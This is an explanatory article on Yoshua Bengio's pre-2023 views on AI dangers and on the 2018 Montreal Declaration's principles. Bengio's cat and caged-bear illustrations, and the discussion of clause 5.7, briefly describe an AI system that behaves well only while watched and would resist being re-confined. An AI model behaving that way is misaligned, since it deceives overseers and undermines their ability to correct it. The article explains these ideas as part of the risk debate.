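# Yoshua Bengio's views on AI risk before 2023 and the Montreal Declaration

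## Who was Yoshua Bengio before 2023, and what was the debate about AI's dangers?

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the three researchers most closely associated with deep learning, the method behind most current artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 the wider public has known him mainly for his warnings that AI might escape human control. He had already been speaking about AI's dangers for about eight years, but mostly about autonomous weapons, concentrated power, manipulation, discrimination and lost jobs. He also helped steer the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ethical principles published in December 2018.

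### From a fringe subject to the Turing Award

Bengio, who comes from Paris and grew up in Montreal, became interested in neural networks as a graduate student at McGill University in the mid-1980s, when AI courses taught logic, symbols and hand-written rules. He told Mohan (2024), in a podcast interview, that nobody else at his university cared about neural networks and that he mostly read the papers alone. He was drawn to the idea that a few simple principles, like the laws of physics, might explain intelligence. If a machine can learn what it needs to know, researchers need only specify the learning method, which may come to a few equations, instead of writing down a vast stock of knowledge.

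An artificial neural network is a program made of many small calculating units, loosely modelled on brain cells and joined by adjustable connections. Deep learning arranges these units in many layers and trains them on data. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of conversations with AI researchers, Ford and one of his subjects agree that in a network that recognises photographs, early layers pick out edges, later ones corners, and the last ones whole objects. During training, the network produces an answer for an example, a program measures the error, and an algorithm called backpropagation works back through the layers to calculate how each connection should change. After millions of examples, the network can recognise cats without anyone having written a rule for doing so.

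Much of Bengio's work concerned how such networks represent meaning. Each word becomes a long list of numbers, and words with related meanings get similar lists, so the list for "cat" resembles the one for "dog" but not the one for "table". In 2000 he presented language models built on this idea, which he described to Mohan as ancestors of today's large language models. In 2014 his group added "attention", which lets a translation program focus on a few words of the source text at a time. The transformer, the 2017 design that underlies modern chatbots, stacks many such mechanisms, so much of the technology that alarmed him in 2023 descends from his own laboratory's work.

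That laboratory dates from 1993, when he joined the Université de Montréal after research posts at MIT and AT&T Bell Laboratories. According to his website, it grew into Mila, the Quebec AI institute, with about 300 researchers. Success came late because deep networks needed more computing power than anyone had and more digital data than existed before the consumer internet. *Can This Startup Break Big Tech’s Hold on A.I.?*, a Fortune magazine profile by Vara (2018), reports that Michael Mozer, a fellow researcher, remembered watching Bengio at conferences and thinking "Poor Yoshua, he's so out of it". Once the computing power and data arrived, results came quickly. In 2012 a group under Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto far outdid older methods on ImageNet, a large image collection used to test computer vision systems. On 27 March 2019 the ACM (2019), the main professional body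 in computing, gave Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun of New York University the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing.

### The companies arrive

By then the field had largely moved from universities to companies. Google, IBM and Microsoft were working on neural networks for speech recognition around 2010, and by 2012 Google had them on its phones. In 2013 Google recruited Hinton and Facebook hired LeCun, though both kept academic posts. Bengio stayed in academia, and was still a full-time professor when he met Knight (2018) for *One of the fathers of AI is worried about its future*. He told Ford that he valued the freedom to work for the common good, enjoyed working with students, and wanted to remain in Montreal at a time when joining a company meant moving to California or New York. His colleagues saw him as the last purist. Pedro Domingos, a professor at the University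 of Washington, told Vara that he had once asked Bengio for students who wanted research posts, and that Bengio had replied that he could not even keep them until graduation.

Bengio has consistently said that this move made him think about AI's effects on society. In December 2018 he wrote in The Conversation that he had entered the field to understand intelligence, not to make products, and that the spread of AI outside the laboratory now forced a choice about its use. He added that governments and journalists listened to him because of his scientific standing, and that this gave him a duty to speak. He tells much the same story in a 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

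### His own ties to industry

Yoshua Bengio stayed in the university, but his work still received company money. The press list on his website includes a research chair that the games company Ubisoft funded in 2011, a Google grant of $3.37 million in November 2016, laboratories that IBM and Samsung opened in Montreal in 2017 to be near his group, and a further C$3.9 million from Google to Mila in 2020. Vara wrote in 2018 that Big Tech largely funded his laboratory.

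He also had advisory and business roles. When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a non-profit laboratory, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs, it listed Bengio as one of five advisers. In October 2016 he co-founded Element AI, a Montreal company that would build AI for organisations unable to build their own, while its researchers kept their university posts. This was meant to slow the loss of talent to the largest technology companies. Microsoft invested within two months, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Microsoft invests in Montreal AI company* (2016). Element AI soon switched from small customers to the world's 2,000 largest companies because small ones had too little data. According to Insurance-Canada.ca (2020), the American software company ServiceNow bought it in late 2020 and made Bengio a technical adviser.

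These ties drew criticism. Vara doubted that a firm selling AI to big corporations would do much against concentrated wealth, and Domingos called Bengio "a little naive". Timnit Gebru, a researcher on bias in AI and a friend of Bengio's, told him that signing letters against weapons conflicted with training a mostly male, white and Asian group of AI researchers. A harsher reading is that Bengio's start-up and corporate grants gave him reasons to call talk of doom exaggerated. The ties probably matter, but they explain less than one might expect, because over the same years he asked governments to regulate these companies. In 2018 he also joined a boycott of a Korean university over a military project with the defence arm of Hanwha, a major investor in Element AI.

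### The argument over superintelligence

The public debate about AI's dangers began in earnest in 2014. That year, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that machines far more capable than people could end human control of the future. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and gave $10 million for research on keeping it beneficial. Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, from March 2015, quotes both remarks to rebut them.

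The warnings were about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent harm to humanity's future. The fear was that human-level AI, a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks, could lead to such an outcome. Most writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean the same thing as human-level AI. Bengio once distinguished between the two. In June 2019 he told Takahashi (2019), in *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI*, that he was confident of machines as intelligent as humans but that "completely general intelligence is a different story".

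People who argued about AI's dangers in these years often had different things in mind. One was misuse, which is harm done by people who use AI maliciously or irresponsibly. For example, a government might use face-recognition software to track its own citizens wherever they go, and the software would be working as the government intended. Bengio told Ford in 2018 that existing science would allow such a system within a few years.

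Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and cannot correct. In an illustration Bengio gave Mohan only in 2024, an owner scolds a cat for climbing on the kitchen table, and the cat learns to stay off it while the owner is in the room. A caged grizzly bear rewarded with fish likewise behaves for as long as good behaviour is its only way to get fish. If it works out how to open the cage, it will take the fish, and it will then have a reason to stop anyone from locking it up again. The bear, which need not be malicious, stands for a system trained to maximise a reward. Value alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. Biased software does not fit neatly under either misuse or loss of control, because its makers did not want the bias and the software does not resist correction. Bengio now counts it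 as an early case of misalignment.

Many AI researchers thought the alarm overblown. Michael Littman of Brown University called enslavement or destruction by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction", as Polhemus (2015) records in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*. LeCun said that human-level AI was so hard to reach that superintelligence could wait. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Scientific American, objected that the pessimists were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. His point counters the fear that machines will want to dominate people, but it does little to address the concern that a machine could cause harm while pursuing an unrelated goal. The more serious objection, which people who built AI systems tended to make, was that superintelligence was a long way off.

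In January 2015 the two camps signed the same document. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with existential risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January. It released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on 11 January, according to Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). The signatories include Bostrom, Hawking and Musk, as well as Bengio, Hinton and LeCun. They could all sign because the letter asked only for research: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Many newspapers nevertheless took it as a call to protect humanity from machines. Bart Selman, a Cornell professor who had signed, said its purpose was to calm that sort of hysteria, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*.

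Bengio's signature therefore shows little about how much danger he saw. Two months later he complained in Popular Science of "fear-mongering" and worried that people who believed the claims of extreme danger might attack researchers. LeCun and Dileep George, an AI entrepreneur, appear as sceptics in the same article, and both had also signed the letter. It was common in the field to support safety research while being irritated by the alarm. In January 2016 Bengio repeated this position to Knight (2016) in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, saying that the eventual consequences of AI deserved discussion but that misuse worried him more than computers taking over.

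### What he said then and what he remembers now

Since 2023 Bengio has described his earlier views often and candidly. But he wrote the 2023 essay to explain a change of mind, and such accounts tend to exaggerate how much the person's views changed. Two points in his accounts can be checked against the interviews.

On timing, Bengio writes in the essay that human-level AI had seemed to him "decades to centuries away". When Ford asked for his best guess in 2018, he refused to give one and said only that it would not happen in the next few years. In 2019 he told Takahashi, "It could be ten years, it could be 100 years." He also said in both interviews that human-level AI was still a long way off, which supports his general recollection. The time span is less certain, since "decades to centuries" leaves out the ten years he allowed for in 2019. He may well have privately expected it to take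 longer than he said publicly.

The other is misuse. In the essay he criticizes himself for "looking the other way" on misuse and catastrophe, and says he had never thought to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous. Yet he had stressed misuse in 2016, and he wrote in The Conversation that new knowledge can serve harmful purposes as well as good ones. The statements are partly compatible, because the essay is about catastrophes and whether researchers should withhold code, while the earlier remarks were about weapons, advertising and jobs. Still, someone who read only the essay would get the wrong impression of his earlier views.

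The older sources also have faults. Most are short interviews, and journalists reuse quotations. In June 2018 Vara quoted Bengio on the danger of people using AI irresponsibly or for personal gain, but the words come from an interview he gave in January 2017 (Conn, 2017, *Yoshua Bengio Interview*), so the two sources count as one piece of evidence. For some things, such as what he read and how it affected him, his later recollections are the only source. Statements from before 2023 are evidence of his public position at the time, and later ones are evidence of how he remembers it.

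### Main statements and events, 2015 to 2022

- 11 January 2015: The Future of Life Institute releases its letter on research priorities, with Bengio among the signatories.
- March 2015: He criticises "fear-mongering" about AI in Popular Science.
- 28 July 2015: The Future of Life Institute (2015) issues an open letter for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which he signs.
- 11 December 2015: OpenAI announces its founding and names him as an adviser.
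- 29 January 2016: MIT Technology Review publishes his interview with Knight on misuse and machine takeover.
- 25 October 2016: Element AI launches.
- January 2017: He signs the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines for beneficial AI, despite doubts about some of the wording.
- August 2017: He joins Musk and other company founders in a letter against autonomous weapons, the subject of the World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017).
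- 2 November 2017: A forum at the Université de Montréal produces the first draft of the Montreal Declaration.
- April 2018: He joins the boycott of the Korean university KAIST over autonomous weapons.
- July 2018: He signs a global pledge against AI weaponry.
- 2018: He tells Ford that superintelligence scenarios are "science fiction" as far as he is concerned.
- 4 December 2018: Supporters sign the Montreal Declaration before about 500 people.
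- 27 March 2019: The ACM announces the Turing Award.
- 7 June 2019: He tells Takahashi that the biggest risk from AI is a threat to democracy and social stability.
- About 2019: He reads a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on controlling AI (known from his 2023 essay).
- May 2020: He and his collaborators present COVI, a contact-tracing app for COVID-19.
- 2020 to 2022: He leads the working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.
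- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT; by his later account, his views began to shift over the following winter.

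## Which dangers of AI did Bengio think most pressing?

Bengio put autonomous weapons first, writing in The Conversation that they had concerned him "from the get-go". On 30 April 2019, Canadian members of parliament asked him which uses of AI needed attention soonest, and he named military and security uses, according to the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2019). He did not rank the rest. That June he told Takahashi that killer drones, paid political influence on social networks, power in few hands and unrest from rapid automation were all part of a single threat to democracy. Most of these dangers are forms of misuse. "You can't blame the inventor of algebra for war," he said in The New York Times' *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About ‘Killer Robots.’* (2019), but he also wanted regulation and a treaty against killer robots.

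### Weapons that kill without a human decision

Lethal autonomous weapons select and kill people without a human decision. Bengio usually had in mind drones that could use computer vision to recognise and attack a person. Jacques Gourde, a committee member, asked whether somebody could give such a system a list of all Canadian parliamentarians to kill within a week. Bengio thought this quite plausible, since the only obstacles were technological.

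His moral argument was that deciding to kill requires an understanding of the people involved and of right and wrong. A soldier with that understanding may refuse an order. Bengio told Ford that no existing or foreseeable AI had it, and for the same reason he opposed letting a machine decide whether a prisoner should go free. His security argument, made in The Conversation, was that these weapons "could destabilize the world order". One reason, he told the committee, was that an arms race between countries would make killer drones so widely available that even terrorists could easily get them.

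The two arguments are independent. A machine with much better judgement would weaken the moral argument, but an arms race in such machines could still let terrorists obtain them.

Ford challenged the moral argument. He said that a robot guard could let an attacker shoot first, which no human guard would do, and so might save lives. If its makers programmed it correctly, it would also not be racist. Bengio conceded that this "might be the case one day" but said that computers, however precise, did not understand the human context. He preferred an imperfect human judge to a machine that did not understand what it was doing. This answers only part of Ford's argument, because his guard is safer for being expendable, whether or not it understands anything. A guard that waits for the first shot has less need to guess who is hostile, but it must still work out who fired and who is a bystander, and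 on that point Bengio's reply is persuasive. His concession means that the moral objection, at least as he put it to Ford, applied to the machines of the time and might not apply to later ones.

### Killing people and destroying drones

Bengio did not want to ban AI from the military. He told Ford that weapons that destroy killer robots would be a good thing, but that having robots kill humans was immoral. He made the same distinction in a November 2018 interview with Knight, which Slashdot's *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern AI, is Worried* reproduces in part. He said that defensive weapons "kill off drones", while offensive ones target people.

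This distinction was part of his answer to people who said that a rogue country would build the weapons anyway. He agreed that nobody could prevent this completely, but said that laws and treaties could make such a country feel guilty, and that other countries could meanwhile build defences. When Knight asked whether AI experts should then work with the military, he said that would be fine if the military had the right moral values. He did not completely trust the military, because military organisations "tend to put duty before morality". He told Conn that he had been alarmed to learn, at a conference in January 2017, that militaries were already playing with words to obscure their use of AI in weapons.

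As evidence that stigma works, Bengio cited the treaty against anti-personnel mines, which countries signed in Canada in the 1990s. The United States did not join, but he said companies gradually stopped making the mines because of the stigma. He wanted Canada to lead again on autonomous weapons, even if the United States, China and Russia refused to sign. The precedent is encouraging, but autonomous weapons are probably harder to stigmatise than mines, which are easy to identify. A drone that picks its own victims may differ from one that a person steers only in its software. Defensive and offensive systems are also hard to separate, since engineers could adapt some of the software that tracks a drone to track a vehicle with people in it.

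### The boycott of KAIST

By 2018 Bengio had signed the 2015 and 2017 open letters against autonomous weapons, both addressed to the United Nations. The letter to KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, had a narrower target and a quicker result. On 20 February 2018 KAIST opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. According to Fortune (2018), the local press reported that the centre planned to finish AI software for missiles, crewless submarines and armed drones by the end of the year.

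Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, organised a boycott, which the Future of Life Institute (2018) publicised on 4 April. In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and other researchers promised not to visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The letter had 56 signatories, according to the South China Morning Post's *Boycott ends after South Korean university pledges to not build ‘killer robots’*.

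Shin soon replied that KAIST had no intention of developing such weapons. Walsh said at first that this left "some questions unanswered" (Crowder, 2018), but the boycott ended on 9 April, according to TechCentral.ie's *Killer robot boycott ends*.

Bengio told Ford that the letter was "working". It produced a public promise within days. It is less clear whether it changed any research, because Shin denied ever intending to build such weapons, and the promise depended on a phrase that nobody had defined. Walsh himself wondered, in remarks carried by NDTV, how anyone could keep meaningful control of an unmanned submarine that was under water and out of contact. A university also needs foreign colleagues in a way that a defence ministry does not, so the episode is weak evidence of whether the same pressure would work on an army.

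### One country's veto

Walsh hoped that KAIST's promise would add weight to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which had become formal in November 2017. By the spring of 2018, 22 countries had called for a pre-emptive ban. Bengio was pessimistic about the procedure. He told Takahashi that the UN Secretary-General had condemned the weapons, but that UN committees often decide on treaties by consensus, so "if just one country in the committee says no, there's no treaty." He blamed this on governments' fear of losing sovereignty to a higher authority. A treaty like the one on landmines avoids the veto because willing countries can sign it without the others, but it leaves the unwilling ones free to build the weapons.

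The Geneva talks continued for years without producing a treaty, which fits Bengio's complaint. But the voting rule may not be the main obstacle, because the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. A majority vote might have produced a treaty years ago, but the largest military powers could still have declined to join it.

### Power in few hands

Bengio worried that technology companies' success in AI reinforces itself. A company with many customers collects more data, which improves its products and attracts more customers. Its profits also fund laboratories, and the best laboratories attract the best scientists. In September 2017, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence pioneer calls for the breakup of Big Tech*, he said that AI "naturally lends itself to a winner take all" and that concentrated wealth leads to concentrated power, which is dangerous for democracy.

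He told Takahashi that data matter so much because the learning methods are generic, "like math", and almost all the information in a trained system comes from the data. A rival can therefore copy the method from published papers and still lack the data that make the product good. His own company, Element AI, had run into this problem when its small customers turned out to have too little data.

The Axios headline is stronger than Bengio's quoted answer. When the reporter asked whether governments should break up the companies, he said governments should enforce antitrust laws, which might or might not lead to a break-up. "Governments have become so meek in front of companies," he added. Axios also noted that he was consulting for IBM at the time.

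As another remedy, he recommended data trusts to the Canadian parliament and at a London talk, which the Macau Daily Times covered in *Deep learning ‘godfather’ Bengio worries about China’s use of AI* (2019). A single user has no bargaining power and must accept Facebook's terms. A trust would hold many people's data, allow their use only for certain purposes, and negotiate with companies much as a union negotiates wages. This fits his diagnosis because it targets the data themselves. But a trust would need a very large membership, because a company can do without a small trust's data.

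Bengio also told Conn in 2017 that people are more likely to misuse AI in violent and unequal societies, so sharing its benefits widely was "very central to the safety question". He stated this as a belief and gave no evidence for it.

### Surveillance and the Rekognition letter

Face recognition could give governments a similar advantage by helping them find and punish opponents. Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* reports that Bengio told *Nature* in an interview that people in power can use AI "to keep that power, and to increase it". His main example was China, where, according to the Macau Daily Times, the government had begun using cameras and face recognition to monitor everything from jaywalking to political dissent. Bengio called this "the 1984 Big Brother scenario" and said that the use of faces to track people "should be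 highly regulated".

He thought the danger extended beyond China. He told Ford that democracies could slide into autocracy with the equipment already installed. He also told the committee that China was selling such systems to authoritarian governments, and that Canada might need rules to keep its own companies from making similar sales.

In April 2019, Bengio and 25 other researchers, some of them employees of Google, Microsoft and Facebook, published a letter asking Amazon to stop selling its face-analysis service, Rekognition, to police, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award Winner*. The letter defended a study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto and Joy Buolamwini of MIT, who had found that Rekognition made far more errors when guessing the gender of darker-skinned women in photographs than that of lighter-skinned men. Amazon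 had replied that it could not reproduce the results, and that the study had used Rekognition wrongly and treated one type of facial software as a proxy for another. The 26 researchers pointed out that IBM and Microsoft had reproduced the study's data and used it to improve their own systems.

Amazon's last objection has some merit, because guessing a stranger's gender is a different task from matching a face to a police photograph. But the American Civil Liberties Union had also tested matching, and Rekognition had wrongly paired 28 members of Congress with mugshots. The letter's main demand did not depend on either error rate. VentureBeat quotes the signatories as writing that there were "no laws or required standards" to keep Rekognition from infringing civil liberties. This was the stronger argument, because a more accurate system would treat dark-skinned women more fairly but would also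 track everyone better.

Amazon suspended police use of the software for one year in June 2020 and extended the suspension until further notice in May 2021 (Dastin, 2021). The suspension came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which probably influenced Amazon more than a letter from the year before. US lawmakers were still working on legislation in September 2026, when they revived a bill that would require Congress to explicitly authorise federal biometric systems, according to Kimery (2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

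### Advertising that knows its audience

Bengio's concern about manipulation began with ordinary advertising. A company that knows a lot about someone can choose the message most likely to influence them, and AI makes that choice more accurate. He told Ford that this was dangerous for democracy when the message was political and could harm people's health when it was commercial. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, had just brought the subject into the news.

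Bengio said that Canada forbids advertising aimed at children (the ban is in fact a Quebec law) because it is immoral to manipulate such vulnerable minds. But he argued that everyone is vulnerable to some degree, "and if it weren't the case, then advertising wouldn't work." He also thought that advertising harmed competition, because large companies could use their brands to hold back small ones.

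The argument may be too broad, since it counts against persuasion in general. Bengio narrowed it by objecting most to messages that lead people to act against their own well-being, but he did not say who would judge that, and he cited no measurements of how much targeting changes votes. His proposals were also vague. He said that society should prevent such influence "as much as possible" and that governments should set rules for social networks. He was more specific when he told the committee that the law should in future require that people know whether they are talking to a machine. In April 2019 he thought this was not yet urgent because machines were poor at imitating humans.

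### Discrimination and the policing loop

Bengio wrote in The Conversation that AI systems discriminate mostly because they learn from records of human behaviour, which is itself discriminatory. He gave less weight to the shortage of women in the field as a cause. Deleting sensitive facts from the data does not solve the problem. He told the committee that an insurer may never ask about race, but in some places a customer's neighbourhood is a good indication of it, and the software can learn the connection by itself.

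Researchers had methods for removing such hidden information, but these made predictions somewhat less accurate. Insurers lose money when their predictions are less accurate, because they set premiums by predicting what each customer will cost. A company that corrects for bias therefore loses business to one that does not, and Bengio concluded that governments must require all companies to correct for it. He wanted companies to document what data they used, where the data came from and what objective they trained the system to meet, so that an expert could examine the system and order tests. He preferred this to a law requiring an explanation of every decision, which might rule out machine learning altogether.

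He also warned of a feedback loop in policing. When police use software to find high-risk areas and send more officers there, the officers report more crimes, and the new statistics "will strengthen the biases of the system".

To check this with an invented example, suppose two districts have 100 offences each, the police split their patrols 60 to 40 between them, and officers record offences in proportion to patrols. The records then show 60 offences in the first district and 40 in the second, although the true numbers are equal. If the police assign the next patrols in proportion to these records, the split stays at 60 to 40. The bias persists without growing, and each year's figures seem to confirm it.

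The imbalance between the districts grows if the police respond more than proportionally to the records. Suppose they assign patrols in proportion to the square of each district's records. A ratio of 3 to 2 then becomes 9 to 4, which gives the first district about 69% of the patrols. After another round the ratio is 81 to 16, and the first district gets about 84%. Something like this could happen if commanders concentrate officers in the areas the software ranks highest.

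The loop can also weaken a bias. If residents reported half the offences in each district, and only the other half depended on patrols, the proportional rule would bring the first district's share down to about 53% in one round and closer to half after that. So Bengio was right that such a system can entrench a bias, but whether it strengthens one depends on how the police use the output and where their records come from.

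### Jobs and basic income

Bengio told Ford that fears of mass job losses were not overhyped. He was unsure only whether the change would take one decade or three. He thought companies could automate a great deal with existing science even if basic research stopped at once. When Gourde asked the following year whether a large part of the population could be out of work within 10 to 20 years, Bengio said it was "quite possible". He expected routine work to go first. In courier firms, software had already replaced the dispatchers who assigned parcels, but the couriers who delivered them were harder to replace. He did not worry about medical jobs, because patients would always need the judgement of professionals.

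He recommended preparing early, because schools and welfare systems can take a decade to change. Borrowing a comparison from LeCun, he said that countries could have avoided much of the misery of the Industrial Revolution if they had built their social safety nets in the 19th century instead of waiting until the 1940s and 1950s. He thought there would be much less than a century to adjust this time.

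Bengio was open-minded about basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He told Ford that people should drop the moral assumption that those who do not work should have no income, and run pilot experiments to find out what is best for the economy and for people's happiness. Pilots can show whether recipients work less or feel better, but they are less informative about the situation he feared, in which millions lose their jobs at once and the government must fund payments to all of them. He went further in The Conversation, saying that computer scientists strongly supported "a sort of guaranteed wage".

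### Why companies could not regulate themselves

"Self-regulation is not going to work," Bengio said in the Nature interview that Common Dreams reports. He told Ford that companies mainly maximise profits and are not completely transparent about what they do. His better argument, which he used about insurers, is that if good conduct costs money, the companies that choose it lose out to their competitors. This would be true even if companies were neither greedy nor dishonest. After the Rekognition letter, he told Bloomberg that he hoped for internal company rules as well as government regulation, so that "the best-behaving companies are not at a disadvantage". He also told Takahashi that companies probably wanted to be seen as responsible and might improve under social pressure.

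A common objection to regulation is that it drives investment away. Peter Kent, another member of the committee, said that Facebook had hinted during a visit that it might stop funding AI in Montreal if Canada tightened its rules. Bengio advised the committee to ignore such statements. He said that governments paid for most of the research centres, and that Facebook had come to Montreal because it needed to recruit there.

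Bengio favoured separate rules for each industry rather than one law covering all of AI. He wanted them written with experts who understood both the ethics and the technology, and he accepted that existing laws might sometimes be enough once the courts had tested them. The Montreal Declaration, which he had helped to write, was meant to supply principles for such rules. He wanted treaties for weapons and other problems that cross borders. He expected some countries to stay out and others to weaken the terms, but he told the committee that some international regulation was "better than none, by far".

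## What is the Montreal Declaration, and what was Bengio's part in it?

The Montreal Declaration (2018) is a short text of ten ethical principles, each with a few numbered clauses. It is addressed to people who develop AI, anyone who wants to contest bad uses of it, and politicians. Any person or organisation can sign it. It has no legal force, but Bengio hoped it would guide new laws on AI.

### From seven values to ten principles

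The Université de Montréal presented a first draft at its forum on 2 November 2017 and opened the public consultation the next day. Specialists in ethics, law, public policy and AI had based the draft on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. According to the Montréal Declaration's website, more than 500 citizens, experts and representatives of interested groups then took part in 15 deliberation workshops over three months.

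Groups of five to eight people, each with a facilitator, discussed invented scenarios set in 2025. In one, a kitchen appliance plans a couple's weekly menus and sends data about their sleep and diet to their health insurer. Participants asked whether a dinner of burgers and fries would raise the couple's premium, and proposed overhauling consumer protection law. In another, a robot called Vigilo looks after Soline, an elderly woman with dementia, and her family can check every conversation she has with it. Participants wondered whether she would want her family to know everything.

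Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the project, gave somewhat larger figures in his testimony to a parliamentary committee, which is available on openparliament.ca. He described more than 20 events over eight months, some of them in Paris and Brussels, as well as an online consultation. His total probably includes sessions held after the first round of workshops. He said experts could clarify ethical dilemmas but should not settle them alone in a diverse society, and that the public would not trust AI without having a say in it.

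The final text has ten principles. Solidarity, inclusion, prudence and environmental sustainability are new headings, and equity replaced justice. Knowledge no longer has its own heading, but it still appears in clauses on digital literacy and open research. The university launched the Declaration on 4 December 2018 at Montreal's Society for Arts and Technology.

### One of eighteen writers

Bengio sat on the steering committee, as Common Dreams noted, and the credits list him as one of 18 writers. Only four of the 18 were professors of computer science, and more than half of the others came from philosophy, ethics or law. The credits don't show who wrote which clause, so a clause that matches one of Bengio's opinions may have come from someone else.

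Dilhac shared the scientific direction with Christophe Abrassart of the university's School of Design, who ran the citizen workshops. Nathalie Voarino, a doctoral student in bioethics, was the scientific coordinator. *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence* (Dilhac, Abrassart and Voarino, 2018) gives the full account of the consultation, its results and the recommendations that followed. Bengio is not one of its authors.

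Bengio was more prominent as an advocate. Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) invited all citizens to sign, and he wrote in The Conversation that the text rested on "vast consensus" after consultations on the internet and in bookstores. That claim is probably too strong, because people who volunteer to discuss AI ethics are unlikely to be typical of the public, and the participants started from values that experts had chosen.

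### The ten principles and how to read them

1. Well-being: AI must permit the well-being of all sentient beings to grow.
2. Autonomy: AI must respect people's autonomy and increase their control over their lives.
3. Privacy and intimacy: AI and data-collection systems must not intrude on people's private lives.
4. Solidarity: AI must be compatible with bonds between people and between generations.
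5. Democratic participation: AI must be intelligible, justifiable and open to public scrutiny and control.
6. Equity: AI must contribute to a just and equitable society.
7. Diversity and inclusion: AI must not reduce cultural diversity or narrow people's choice of how to live.
8. Prudence: everyone who develops AI must anticipate harmful consequences and take steps to avoid them.
9. Responsibility: AI must not lessen human responsibility for decisions.
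10. Sustainable development: AI must be compatible with strong environmental protection.

The writers stated that the order of the principles does not reflect their importance, although one may weigh more than another in particular circumstances. They also wanted readers to interpret the principles together, so that each one stops where another begins to apply. As an example, Dilhac told the committee that privacy may count for less in medicine if using the data improves patients' health, which serves the well-being principle, and if each patient consents, which satisfies the autonomy principle.

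In Dilhac's example, the other principles lead to the same answer about when privacy should give way. The method is less helpful when two principles clearly apply and require opposite actions, because the Montreal Declaration names nobody to decide between them.

### The clauses nearest to Bengio's concerns

Clause 9.3 of the Montreal Declaration deals with autonomous weapons: "The decision to kill must always be made by human beings". Clause 9.2 requires humans to make other serious decisions only "where time and circumstance permit", but clause 9.3 has no such exception, so an army could not excuse an automatic killing by saying it had no time. If an officer ordered a drone to kill anyone carrying a rifle in an area, and the drone then selected the victims, the clause does not settle whether a human made the decision. The Declaration also does not call for a treaty or a ban on building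 such weapons, both of which Bengio wanted.

Clause 7.6 addresses concentrated power by requiring enough variety in each category of AI service to prevent "de facto monopolies". It appears under the diversity principle, and the stated reason is individual freedom. No single company can supply variety, so in practice the duty must fall on governments. Bengio attributed monopoly to the possession of data, which clause 6.7 addresses more directly by supporting shared algorithms and open training data. Clause 6.5 would recognise what people do online as labour that creates value, which resembles the reasoning behind the data trusts Bengio later recommended.

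Under clause 6.2, which is more ambitious, AI development "must help eliminate relationships of domination" based on differences of power, wealth or knowledge. A rule against making domination worse would be easier to apply. If every system had to meet clause 6.2 separately, a program that improves weather forecasts might fail, so the clause makes more sense as a goal for AI development as a whole.

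Under clause 2.5, on propaganda, nobody may develop AI to spread lies, and designers should try to contain their spread. The first part depends on the developer's purpose, so it would not cover a chatbot that often gives false answers but was not built to deceive. The second part could apply to a social network whose software promotes false stories because they attract attention. Clause 3.4, which is closer to Bengio's complaint about advertising, forbids using profiles of people's personal preferences to influence them without their free and informed consent.

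Clause 5.7 is the most relevant to Bengio's later fears. It requires that people be able to verify "at all times" that AI systems are doing what their makers programmed them to do. This is hard to do with deep learning, because a trained network contains no list of instructions for an inspector to compare with its behaviour. Tests show only how the network behaves under test, and it may behave differently at other times, like the cat in Bengio's later illustration, which behaved well while its owner was watching. The clause does not require that people be able to correct or switch off a system that fails the check.

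### Should a laboratory publish a powerful model?

Suppose a laboratory has trained a powerful AI model and is deciding whether to let anyone download it. Outsiders could study and improve the model, but some might use it to do harm, and the laboratory could not recall the copies.

Clause 5.10 favours publication: "Artificial intelligence research should remain open and accessible to all." Clause 8.2 gives the main reason for withholding research, advising restricted access when misuse both "endangers public health or safety and has a high probability of occurrence".

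If there is a 1% chance that somebody will use the model to start an epidemic that kills ten million people, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths. The misuse would endanger public health, but 1% is not a high probability in any ordinary sense, so clause 8.2 does not advise restriction. If a second model has a 90% chance of helping criminals kill ten people, its expected toll is nine deaths, and it meets both conditions. The clause therefore advises restricting only the second model, although the first has an expected toll about 11,000 times as high.

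The wording is partly defensible, because clause 8.2 refers to a high probability of misuse, not of catastrophe. If malicious people are almost certain to try to misuse the model, and each attempt has a small chance of causing an epidemic, both conditions arguably hold. The clause still doesn't cover misuse that is itself improbable, however terrible the result.

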